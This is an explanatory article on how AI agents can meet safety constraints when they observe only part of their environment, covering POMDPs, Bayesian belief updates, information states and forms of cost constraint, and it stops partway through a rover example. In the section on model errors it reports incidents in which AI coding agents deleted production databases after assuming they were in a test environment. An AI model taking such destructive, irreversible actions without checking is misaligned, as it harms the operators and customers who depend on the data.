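# How AI agents can act safely when they observe only part of their environment

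## The decision problem: acting on a state the agent cannot see

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions to achieve a goal, such as a warehouse robot, the software that steers a car, or a language model that runs commands on somebody's computer. Hardly any agent observes its whole environment. A car's camera does not show what is behind a parked van, and a command line often does not show whether a server holds customers' records or test data. But safety requirements apply to the actual environment, including the parts the agent cannot see. A rule against hitting pedestrians covers the pedestrian behind the van, so an agent can break it without ever seeing that pedestrian. Researchers on safety under partial observability study how an agent can follow such rules when its evidence about the relevant facts is indirect and sometimes misleading.

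The standard model for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It comes from control theory, where *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) described the general framework for processes with a discrete set of states. Operations researchers adopted it, and *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) presented it to the AI community as a formal basis for planning.

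### The parts of the model

The hidden state is the set of facts about the environment that affect outcomes and that the agent does not see directly. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) illustrates this with machine maintenance, where the controller cannot see the internal process and has only outputs that are probabilistically related to it. An action is anything the agent can choose to do, and an observation is the signal it receives afterwards. Reward is a number that measures how well the task is going, and cost is a separate number that measures harm. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has seen and done so far.

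Underneath the POMDP lies a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent does see the state. An MDP can contain a great deal of uncertainty about what an action will do, but none about the situation in which the agent takes it. The POMDP removes that last comfort. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), with these parts:

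- S, a finite set of states, and A, a finite set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ (the dynamics);
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s;
- Ω, a finite set of possible observations;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has just led to state s′ (the observation model).

"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into T and R, that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so earlier history adds nothing for anyone who knows the current state. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight.

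A constrained POMDP adds safety requirements to the POMDP tuple. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines these as a non-negative cost function C(s, a) and a threshold for the expected total cost from the starting belief. C may return a separate number for each kind of harm, each with its own threshold. Other forms of constraint permit different behaviour.

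### Updating the belief

An agent that cannot see the state has to use its history, the full sequence of its past actions and observations, to do better than reacting to its latest observation. Kaelbling and colleagues reject the purely reactive approach with the example of a robot in an office building, which would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. In a POMDP, the agent uses its history through a belief state, a probability distribution b over the hidden states given that history. If the model is correct, the belief contains everything in the history that bears on the current state.

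Storing only the most probable state would be simpler but less safe, because it discards how confident the agent is. An agent with 51% confidence would store the same thing as an agent with 99% confidence, even though only the first should stop and look around.

The update from an old belief b to a new belief b′, after action a and observation o, follows from Bayes' rule. The quantity to compute is Pr(s′ | o, a, b), the probability of state s′ given the new observation. Bayes' rule turns it into

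b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) × Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

The first factor simplifies, because the observation depends only on the resulting state and the action; it is O(s′, a, o). The second expands into a sum over all the states in which the agent might have been before it acted. This gives a calculation in two steps. First the agent predicts, using the dynamics alone:

p(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

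Then it corrects the prediction with what it observed:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) p(s′) / Pr(o | a, b)

In the prediction, b(s) is the old probability of each starting state, and T spreads that probability over the states the action may lead to. In the correction, O raises the probability of states in which the observation was likely and lowers the probability of the others. The denominator, the sum of O(s′, a, o) p(s′) over all s′, makes the new probabilities add up to one. It is also the probability the agent assigned to this observation before receiving it.

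A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both steps. Four cells stand in a row, and the third is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal, but the other three cells look identical. It starts in one of those three with equal probability and tries to move east. The move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and if a wall blocks the way, the agent stays put. The prediction step gives the four cells, from west to east, probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. The agent then sees that it is not at the goal, so the correction step sets the third cell to zero and scales up the rest, giving 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After the agent tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, the easternmost cell has probability 0.736. The agent made the same observation both times, but it learnt roughly where it is because it also knew which way it had tried to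 move.

### The database example

For example, an operator might tell an agent to wipe a database that is either a disposable copy or the live production system that customers depend on. The agent cannot see which it is, so the hidden state has two values, production and copy. The agent initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to production.

The agent has three actions. Wiping earns a reward of 10 in either state, because the agent has done as it was told, but in production it also causes harm, with a cost of 1. Stopping earns 0 and causes no harm. The agent can also check once, for example by looking at recent traffic to the database, which reduces its reward by 1. The check returns "live" with probability 0.8 in production and 0.2 in a copy, perhaps because some automated test is connected to the copy. Otherwise it returns "quiet".

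A check doesn't change the database, so the prediction step leaves the probabilities as they were and only the correction step updates them. The correction step multiplies each state's prior probability by the probability of the reading in that state, then divides each product by the sum of the products.

| Hidden state | Before the check | Prior × "live" | Prior × "quiet" | Belief after "live" | Belief after "quiet" |
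|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31 | 0.02 / 0.74 = 0.027 |
| Copy | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.973 |
| Total | 1 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |

After the check returns "live", the probability of production is only 0.31, even though the check is right four times in five. Copies outnumber production systems nine to one, so the fifth of copies that look live outnumber the production systems that do. The arithmetic is easier to see in odds. The odds of production start at 1 to 9. A "live" result multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives 4 to 9, and a "quiet" result divides them by 4, which gives 1 to 36.

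The agent is still uncertain after either reading. If it wipes only after "quiet", about one in 37 of those wipes will destroy a production system, even if the agent follows the evidence correctly. The agent cannot determine from the update alone whether that rate is acceptable.

### Why designers keep reward and cost apart

The database example measures harm separately from reward. Much work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from the rewards it receives, instead subtracts a penalty from the reward and has the agent maximise the total. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) gives the usual objection that, although a single number may be able to represent the desired behaviour in principle, it is hard in practice to define a reward that balances several aims. It argues that safety fits more naturally as a constraint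 on behaviour. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also separates the two, using reward to measure task performance and cost to measure safety.

The numbers of the example show where the difficulty lies. Three policies matter:

- Wipe at once: reward 10, expected cost 0.1.
- Check, then wipe only after "quiet": reward −1 + 0.74 × 10 = 6.4, expected cost 0.02.
- Stop at once: reward 0, cost 0.

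Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty of λ from the reward for each production system destroyed. Wiping at once is then worth 10 − 0.1λ, and checking first is worth 6.4 − 0.02λ. The agent wipes without checking if the penalty is below 45, checks first if it is between 45 and 320, and refuses the task if it is above 320. A designer can therefore use a penalty to make the agent check, but the penalty must fall in the right interval, which depends on the rest of the problem. If the prior probability that the system is in production were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the agent would start checking only when the penalty passed about 380. The penalty also doesn't directly set the amount of harm, which depends on what the agent chooses to do under that penalty.

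With a separate cost, the designer states directly how much expected cost is tolerable. For instance, a limit of 0.05 forbids wiping at once but allows checking first. Choosing this limit is as much a value judgement as choosing λ, but it concerns only harm, so an operator or a regulator can discuss it without first agreeing on what a completed wipe is worth.

### Actions that are worth taking for what they reveal

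The check does not change the database. It lowers the expected reward by 3.6: 1 for the check itself and 2.6 for the wipes the agent gives up after a "live" reading, most of which would have been harmless. An agent that maximized only reward would never run the check, because wiping earns 10 in both states and no reading could make another action better. The check's only benefit is that it reduces the expected harm from 0.1 to 0.02.

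The check has value only if its result can change what the agent does next. An agent that checks and then wipes regardless of the result ends with a reward of 9 and an expected cost of 0.1, which is worse than if it had not checked.

The best-known problem of this kind is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to show what POMDP policies look like. An agent faces two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a prize, and each arrangement is equally likely. Opening the door with the prize earns 10, and opening the door with the tiger earns −100. The agent can also listen, which earns −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so listening is better. One sound is not enough, because opening the other door at 85% confidence has an expected reward of 8.5 − 15 = −6.5. Over a long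 run, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When the accuracy of listening falls to 0.65, the required difference rises from two to five. The tiger problem counts the danger as negative reward, so even an agent that only maximises reward will listen, whereas in the database example only the cost gives the agent a reason to look.

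In a POMDP, every action affects the state and yields an observation, though the effect may be nil and the observation uninformative. Listening and checking are therefore not a special kind of action, which Kaelbling and colleagues regard as an important feature of the approach. Their office robot may learn that it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall. Likewise, an agent that wipes a database and then sees a burst of customers' error messages learns that customers were using it. A planner that computes expected reward and expected cost over the whole sequence of steps correctly accounts for this information arriving after the harm.

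### Ignorance of the state, of the dynamics and of the observation model

All the calculations above assume that the agent's T and O are correct. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent that plans with beliefs instead of states seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that if the model is correct, the belief matches the true probabilities, so the expected reward under the belief is the true expected reward. The same holds for expected cost. An agent with an incorrect model could therefore calculate that it is within its safety limit while actually exceeding it.

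A belief expresses an agent's ignorance of the state. The agent in the example does not know whether the database is production, so it assigns that possibility a probability of 0.1, which the calculation takes into account. The danger comes when an agent acts as though it had no such doubt. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, published on the Russian news site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) reported that the language model Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database, and that backups saved only part of the data. The report is brief and rests on a single case, but it describes the same mistake as the example.

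Ignorance of the dynamics is a separate problem, because an agent can be right about its current state and wrong about what its action will do. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent had encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the firm's cloud provider. According to the explanation the model generated afterwards, it had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, the firm's test environment, and had not checked whether production used the same volume. Such explanations are weak evidence, and Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, points out that the founder's account relies heavily on the model's diagnosis of itself.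 Landymore adds that the provider later restored the data. If the explanation is accurate, though, confirming that the agent was in staging would not have prevented the loss, because the agent needed to know what the deletion would affect.

Whether the volume served both environments was also a hidden fact. Modellers often handle this kind of uncertainty by adding the unknown feature of the dynamics to the state, giving it a prior probability and updating that probability as observations come in. This works for any uncertainty that somebody has thought to list, but a possibility missing from S has no probability for observations to raise.

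The observation model can be wrong. Suppose the 0.2 probability of a "quiet" reading in production comes from tests during office hours, but the agent runs its check at four in the morning, when almost every production system is quiet. The check works as designed and the agent applies Bayes' rule correctly, yet its probability of 0.027 for production is far too low. Further checks would make the error worse. If the agent took five readings and treated them as independent, five "quiet" readings would lower that probability to about 1 in 9,000, even though all five had the same cause and provided almost no evidence about the state. More evidence reduces uncertainty about the state when the model is correct, but when the model doesn't match the process that produces the observations, which the literature calls misspecification, more evidence can make the agent surer of a false conclusion.

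## What the agent has to remember: belief states and information states

An agent's history of actions and observations grows with every step. With three possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are about 60 million possible histories after ten steps, so no designer can list the right action for each. Agents instead act on a summary of the history. The summary has to be small enough to plan with, but if it omits the only observation that pointed to danger, the agent can no longer act on that warning.

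### Why the belief can replace the history

If the agent's model is correct, the belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the agent's predictions. To plan, the agent needs the expected reward of each action, which is the average of R(s, a) weighted by the belief. It also needs the probability of each possible next observation, which is the denominator of the Bayes update. The update uses only the old belief, the action and the observation, so the agent doesn't need the earlier history. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same expected results under every plan.

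In the database example, suppose the agent can check as often as it likes and the readings are independent. A "live" and a "quiet" cancel out, since they change the odds of production by the same factor in opposite directions. The order of the readings makes no difference, so the agent can replace a log of a hundred checks with one number, the count of "live" readings minus the count of "quiet" readings.

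Planning on beliefs turns the POMDP into a fully observed problem, because the agent always knows its own belief. As Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, recall, this has been common knowledge since Åström's work in 1965, and it makes the methods for ordinary MDPs available. The value V(b) of a belief, the most reward the agent can expect from there on, satisfies

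V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

Here b′ is the updated belief after action a and observation o, and γ is the discount factor. The first sum is the immediate expected reward. The second averages the value of the next belief over the possible observations. A similar recursion gives the expected cost of a fixed policy, with C in place of R and the policy's action in place of the maximum.

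### How hard the exact problem is

The new problem is fully observed, but it has infinitely many states, because even with two hidden states the belief can be any number between 0 and 1. With a finite horizon, a conditional plan specifies an action now, another for each observation that may follow, and so on to the last step. The plan's expected reward is an average of its expected rewards in each hidden state, weighted by the belief, so it is a linear function of the belief. The value function V is the maximum of these linear functions, which makes it convex and piecewise linear. Exact algorithms, beginning with Smallwood and Sondik's, keep only the plans that are best for some belief.

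With three actions and two observations, there are 27 conditional plans of two steps, 2,187 of three steps and more than 14 million of four. Pruning helps in many problems, but not all. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. With an infinite horizon, the general problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can correctly determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given probability of success.

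Discounting makes the infinite horizon more manageable because distant rewards count for little. Subramanian and colleagues show that planning n steps ahead gives the true value to within γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the range of the reward. For γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, a precision of 0.01 takes 149 steps. That computation is finite but infeasible if the planner has to enumerate plans, so in practice nearly everyone approximates.

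### Information states

The belief is often more than the agent needs. Subramanian and colleagues define an information state as any function z = σ(h) of the history h that meets two conditions for every history and every action:

- **Reward:** E[R | h, a] = E[R | σ(h), a]. The summary gives the same expected immediate reward as the full history.
- **Self-prediction:** Pr(z′ | h, a) = Pr(z′ | σ(h), a). The summary gives the same probabilities for its own next value z′ as the full history.

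They prove that an agent that plans using any such summary can do as well as one that plans using the whole history. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the reward condition alone guarantees that the two agents agree on the value of each action. At every earlier step, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, and the two conditions make both terms the same for the two agents.

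The full history meets the conditions trivially, and in a POMDP so does the belief. If the agent sees the state, the state itself is an information state. If it sees the state with a delay, it needs the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since. An information state can be much smaller than a belief. In one maintenance problem, a machine wears out unseen, and the operator can either run it or stop to inspect it and then repair or replace it. The condition in which the operator last left the machine and the time since then form an information state. The operator can record both without knowing how fast the machine wears, whereas computing a belief requires the wear probabilities.

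A predictive state representation (PSR) replaces hidden states with predictions about a few possible future experiments, called tests. Each test is a sequence of actions with the observations they might produce. The PSR stores the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A POMDP with n hidden states needs at most n such predictions. In the version of the database example with repeated checks, the agent needs only the probability p that the next check returns "live". If b is the probability of production, then p = 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.6b, so the agent can store p = 0.26 instead of b = 0.1 without losing information. PSRs suit agents that have to learn their model, because the agent can check predictions about observations directly against data.

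Subramanian and colleagues point out, however, that a PSR is enough to predict observations but not necessarily rewards. It may not be enough to predict costs either. In the original example, the agent can check only once. If nothing it sees after that depends on which database it has, a summary that only predicts observations may have dropped the reading by the time the agent decides whether to wipe.

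### The set of states that are still possible

An agent that judges each strategy by the largest final cost that could occur does not need probabilities. *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2022) studies such agents. For them, the set of states consistent with the history is an information state. When the probabilities are correct, this set is the belief support. The two conditions for an information state carry over with maxima in place of averages, so the summary must give the same largest possible cost as the history and the same set of possible next summaries.

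In the database example, either reading can occur in either state, so production stays in the set of possible states after any number of "quiet" readings. An agent that minimises the worst case therefore never wipes. It is useless for cleaning up databases, but it avoids the error of the agent that checked at four in the morning. Its decision is the same whether a production system looks quiet 20% or 99% of the time, as long as the model treats quiet readings from production as possible. Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2023), in *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems*, defend the approach on similar grounds. They argue that a strategy that is best on average does worse when the assumed probabilities differ from the real frequencies, and that many safety-critical applications need a guarantee for every run. They accept that the resulting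 decisions are more conservative.

When harm adds up over time, the agent needs to remember more than the set of possible states. Suppose one of two servers, A or B, is live, and the agent doesn't know which. It has already deleted files on A, which did 3 units of harm if A is live. It must now make one more deletion, which would do 2 units of harm on A if A is live, or 4 on B if B is live. An agent that remembers only that either server may be live picks A, because 2 is less than 4, but its total harm could then reach 5. Deleting on B would have kept the total to at most 4. *On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2022) solves this by storing, for each state still possible, the most harm the agent may already have done if it is in that state, relative to the largest such value across all states.

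### Summaries that suffice for reward but not for cost

Subramanian and colleagues' conditions cover reward but not a separate cost. In the database example, each action earns the same reward in both states, so a summary that records only whether the agent has checked and whether it has finished meets both conditions exactly. By the theorem, an agent that plans using this summary loses no reward, even though the summary contains no evidence about whether the database is a production database.

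This is an instance of a general pattern that Subramanian and colleagues include among their examples. If the state has two components, and the reward and the future of the first component do not depend on the second, then the first component alone is an information state. They liken the second to a television showing noise, which could distract a learning agent that tries to predict everything it sees. An agent that only maximises reward becomes more efficient by dropping the second component. In the database example, that component is the fact that customers depend on the data.

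Suppose the designer now imposes the limit of 0.05 on expected cost. An agent with the reward-only summary cannot base its choice on the reading, because its summary is the same after "live" as after "quiet". Its best policy is to wipe with probability one half, which earns 5 at an expected cost of 0.05. An agent that stores the reading can check first and wipe only after "quiet". This policy is both more useful and safer, earning 6.4 at an expected cost of 0.02.

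It also distorts any estimate of harm that the agent bases on the summary. If the agent learns from past outcomes how much harm a wipe does, it arrives at 0.1 and applies that figure after every reading. The true expected harm is 0.31 after "live" and 0.027 after "quiet". Because 0.1 is right on average, a test that compares predicted with actual harm over many runs would not reveal the error.

The remedy is to add a condition for each kind of harm:

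E[C | h, a] = E[C | σ(h), a]

The belief meets this condition automatically, since cost depends only on the state and the action. A designer who adds a constraint after the agent is in use can therefore keep the same belief and change only the planning. A summary learned from reward alone may lack the evidence that the new constraint depends on. In that case the designer has to build a new summary, because changing the decision rule cannot recover the missing evidence.

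### Approximate information states

A summary learned from data will meet the conditions only roughly. Subramanian and colleagues define an approximate information state by two error sizes. The agent has a compression σ̂ of the history, an estimate r̂ of the expected reward and an estimate P̂ of the probabilities of the next summary. For every history and action,

|E[R | h, a] − r̂(σ̂(h), a)| ≤ ε

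d( Pr(z′ | h, a), P̂(z′ | σ̂(h), a) ) ≤ δ

where d is a distance between probability distributions. If the agent follows the policy that looks best in this approximate model, its expected total reward falls short of the optimum by at most

2(ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

where ρ measures how widely the estimated values vary between summaries, on a scale that matches the choice of d. When d is the sum of the absolute differences in probability and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound becomes 2ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)².

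An error of ε in the reward can recur at every step, and the discounted sum of these errors is ε/(1 − γ). A wrong prediction of the next summary can make the agent misjudge the value of everything that follows by up to 1/(1 − γ). This error can also recur at every step, so its term in the bound is divided by (1 − γ)². The bound starts with a factor of 2 because the agent may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the one it should have chosen.

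With a discount factor of 0.95, 1/(1 − γ) is 20 and its square is 400. The table gives the largest possible loss when both errors are 0.01. A δ of 0.01 is the error in predicting 50–50 for two outcomes whose true probabilities are 50.5 and 49.5 per cent.

| Discount factor | Highest possible total reward | Loss from ε = 0.01 | Loss from δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
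| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 99 |

At 0.95, the two errors together may reduce the agent's reward by 4.2 out of a possible 20. At 0.99, the bound exceeds the total reward available, so it provides no useful guarantee.

The same reasoning applies to cost if the agent also estimates C to within 0.01. Subramanian and colleagues prove that the error in evaluating any fixed policy is at most half the loss above, and their proof works for cost as well as reward. If costs are between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the estimate of total expected cost could be off by up to 2.1. A policy with an estimated cost of 1 would seem to meet a limit of 1, but its true cost could be as high as 3.1.

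These are worst cases, and the actual error may be far smaller. However, the theorem requires ε and δ to hold for every history, whereas the training method its authors propose minimises a weighted average of the squared errors. If production databases are rare in the training data, an agent can have a tiny average error but a large error in the histories where a wipe does harm.

Rounding the belief is another approximation that fits the theory, and the reward bound shrinks as the rounding gets finer. But rounding can erase a small probability of harm. An agent that rounds to the nearest tenth turns a 0.027 probability of production into zero. If it updates from the rounded belief, no later reading can raise that probability above zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior.

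### Keeping only the recent past

The simplest summary is a window of the latest observations and actions. It requires no learned compression, and it drops the oldest entries first, regardless of whether they matter for reward or cost. Language-model agents face a similar cut-off when a task involves more text than they can take in at once.

Whether that matters depends on filter stability, the property that old information gradually stops affecting the belief. If the process is stable, two agents that start with different beliefs but take the same actions and receive the same observations will converge in their beliefs. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) assume a strong form of this, in which each step multiplies the distance between the two beliefs by at most 1 − κ, for some κ between 0 and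 1. After l steps, at most (1 − κ)ˡ of the original distance remains. The assumption holds, for instance, when the hidden state changes randomly enough compared with how much the observations reveal.

Zaccaria and colleagues treat each window of l actions and l + 1 observations as the state of an ordinary constrained MDP. They prove that, for any policy that acts on windows, the expected total reward and cost in this window model differ from the true ones by at most

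Δ = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

when rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1. Conversely, for every policy that uses the full history there is a window policy whose reward and cost in the window model come within Δ of the original's.

Truncation creates a problem for constraints that doesn't arise with reward alone, because a policy can satisfy the limit in the window model and break it in the real environment. The proposed solution is to plan against a stricter limit. If the real limit is D, every policy that meets D − Δ in the window model also meets D in the real environment. This works only if the problem leaves some room below the limit, and the analysis assumes that there is a policy whose true cost is more than 2Δ below D.

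Suppose each step halves the disagreement (κ = 0.5), the discount factor is 0.95 and the cost limit is 1. A window of 13 steps gives Δ ≈ 0.1, so the designer plans against a limit of 0.9. The guarantee on reward is much weaker at that length. If the most cautious policy stays 0.5 below the limit, the paper's bound allows the best reward in the window model to fall 12.9 short of the true optimum, when the maximum possible reward is 20. With a window of 20 steps, the bound on this shortfall drops to 0.06. But with the five observations and four actions in the paper's experiment, there are already about 4 × 10¹⁷ windows of 13 steps, and each further step multiplies that number by 20.

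Zaccaria and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns a policy from experience. It alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a cost penalty, which rises whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit. They bound both the lost reward and the constraint violation after a finite number of rounds, and believe they are the first to bound both together for this kind of learning. The bounds shrink with longer windows, more rounds and better estimates. In a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without lingering on unsafe squares, lost reward and constraint violation both settled near zero, and longer windows brought them closer to zero.

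The guarantee applies to the average over all the policies the algorithm tries. With a cost limit of 1, a run in which half the policies have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 2 counts as having no violation. The paper states that it guarantees neither the safety of each policy during learning nor the performance of the last policy, which a designer would normally deploy.

The theorem does not cover the database example, because whether the database is in production never changes. An agent that has not checked has a belief of 0.1 that it is in production, and one that has seen a "quiet" reading has a belief of 0.027. If both now see "live", their beliefs rise to 0.31 and 0.1, so the gap grows from 0.07 to 0.21. A "quiet" reading then returns both beliefs to their earlier values, and the cycle can repeat for as long as the readings alternate. A window of recent observations, however long,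 can therefore leave out evidence that still matters, such as an early message from a colleague saying that customers use this server. A running count of "live" readings minus "quiet" ones is a single integer that preserves everything the checks have revealed about both reward and cost.

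## Ways of stating a safety constraint, and what each permits

The limit of 0.05 in the database example was on expected cost, which suits an operator who wants at most one run in twenty to destroy a production database. An operator might instead want the agent never to take more than a 5% risk, whatever it has found out by the time it acts. These two requirements lead to different behaviour, and some requirements tolerate no risk at all.

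### Five forms of constraint

In the formulas below, sₜ, aₜ and hₜ are the state, action and history at step t, γ is the discount factor, b₀ is the starting belief, and F is a set of failure states, such as states where customers have lost their data. The probabilities and averages come from the agent's model under a given policy.

- Expected-cost constraint: E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) | b₀ ] ≤ ĉ. The average total cost, computed once from the starting belief, is at most ĉ.
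- Chance constraint: Pr( sₜ ∈ F for some t | b₀ ) ≤ δ. The probability that the agent ever enters a failure state is at most δ.
- Recursive constraint: W(hₜ) + γᵗ V_C(hₜ) ≤ ĉ for every history hₜ the agent can reach. W is the expected cost of the actions already taken and V_C is the expected cost of the rest of the policy from that point.
- Almost-sure requirement: Pr( sₜ ∈ F for some t | b₀ ) = 0.
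- Worst-case requirement: Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d on every run that the policy makes possible.

Most work on constrained POMDPs limits either the expected cost or the chance of failure, according to the overview in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026). These two constraints can rank plans in opposite orders. Suppose plan X has a 4% chance of destroying ten databases and plan Y has a 10% chance of destroying one. Their expected costs are 0.4 and 0.1 databases, so an expected-cost limit of 0.2 permits Y and forbids X. A 5% limit on the chance of failure permits X and forbids Y, because losing one database and losing ten both count as a single failure.

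A chance constraint can also set a budget for total cost. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires Pr( Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ, so total cost may exceed d in at most a fraction δ of runs. The best action may depend on how much of the budget the agent has already used, and the paper lets the policy depend on the trajectory as well as the current state. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives the example of a gambler who wants to keep losses below a set amount with probability 0.9. Neither constraint limits how far a run can go over the budget.

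Limits on tail risk account for how bad the worst outcomes are. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026) uses conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. If that average is acceptable, at least 95% of outcomes are acceptable too. The paper's controller applies the limit to its current belief at every step, but risk can accumulate over a run. With an independent 1% chance of harm at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one harmful event is 63%. The paper therefore proves a separate bound for the sequence of steps.

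The failure event can be more complicated than entering a bad state. *Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees* (Rossi, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) describes work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. In one example, a rover must not run out of battery before it has finished its scientific work and then left a shadowed region. The designer sets the minimum probability with which the rover must meet this requirement.

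*RAO* (Santana, Thiebaux and Williams, 2016) defines execution risk as the probability that the agent will fail from now on. It equals the probability r(b) that the agent is already in a failure state, given its current belief b, plus 1 − r(b) times the average execution risk after the next observation. Failure ends the run in this setting, so an agent that is still acting can infer that it has not failed, and it must update its belief accordingly. With a 10% risk in each of two steps, the execution risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

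Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019), in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, show that a planner for expected-cost constraints can also solve any problem with a chance constraint computed from the starting belief. They assign a cost to failure so that the expected cost equals the probability of failing. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) likewise turns a chance constraint on a whole trajectory into an expected-cost constraint, by adding information about the past to the state. Chance constraints computed from the starting belief therefore share the weaknesses of expected-cost constraints.

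### Requirements that tolerate no risk

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) requires that the agent never enter a failure set. The paper must therefore assume that, from every starting state, some policy almost surely avoids that set. In the database example, the only such policy is never to wipe. The paper notes that its planner enforces safety in the learned model, not in the environment. The same limit applies to all five forms whenever the probabilities or the list of possible runs come from the agent's own model.

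The almost-sure and worst-case requirements usually agree, but they can differ when bad luck might continue indefinitely. Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, show a case of this with a mining robot, for which they set a minimum payoff in place of a maximum cost. The ore is of one of two types, and the robot thinks the first type has probability 0.9. A successful operation earns at most 50, and each further step of delay halves that figure. The robot has three ways to proceed:

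- It can use the mining mode for the likelier type. This has the highest expected payoff, 45, but if the ore is of the other type the result is a catastrophic failure and a payoff of 0.
- It can identify the ore with a sensor and then mine it, which always earns 25.
- It can use a safe mode, which works with probability 0.6 at each attempt and otherwise changes nothing.

A robot that repeats the safe mode until it works will almost surely mine the ore, with an expected payoff of 37.5. But the attempts could keep failing, so no positive payoff is guaranteed. If the payoff must always be at least 5, the best policy tries the safe mode twice and then uses the sensor. Its expected payoff is 37 and its worst payoff is 6.25.

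The robot's belief about the ore is the same after one failed attempt as after two, but it has to act differently. Each step halves the payoff, so the amount it still needs, valued at the current step, rises from 5 at the start to 10 after one failure and 20 after two. Another safe attempt followed by the sensor guarantees 12.5, which is enough after one failure but not after two. The robot must therefore remember the remaining requirement as well as its belief. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the payoff it can still guarantee depends only on the belief support.

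### How an expected-cost limit permits large risks

An expected-cost constraint limits the average cost over all the histories that might follow from the starting belief, so an agent can exceed the limit in some histories if it stays far enough below it in others. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues illustrate this with a rover in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward than tunnel B, but it contains rocks with probability 0.5, while B has none. Driving over rocks costs 10 in wheel damage, and the limit on expected total cost is 5. The rover's sensor is right with probability 0.8.

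If the sensor reports rocks in tunnel A, the probability of rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of entering it rises to 8. The best policy under the expected-cost constraint still sends the rover into A. This policy meets the limit because the other report is equally likely and lowers the expected cost to 2, so the average over both reports is 5.

Ho and colleagues use a simplified version of the problem for their proof. At the start the rover can take tunnel B, which earns 10 and has an expected cost of 5, or it can approach tunnel A and get a sensor report. After the report it has these options:

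| Sensor report | Probability | Enter A: reward, expected cost | Switch to B: reward, expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky | 0.5 | 12, 8 | 0, 5 |
| Not rocky | 0.5 | 12, 2 | 0, 5 |

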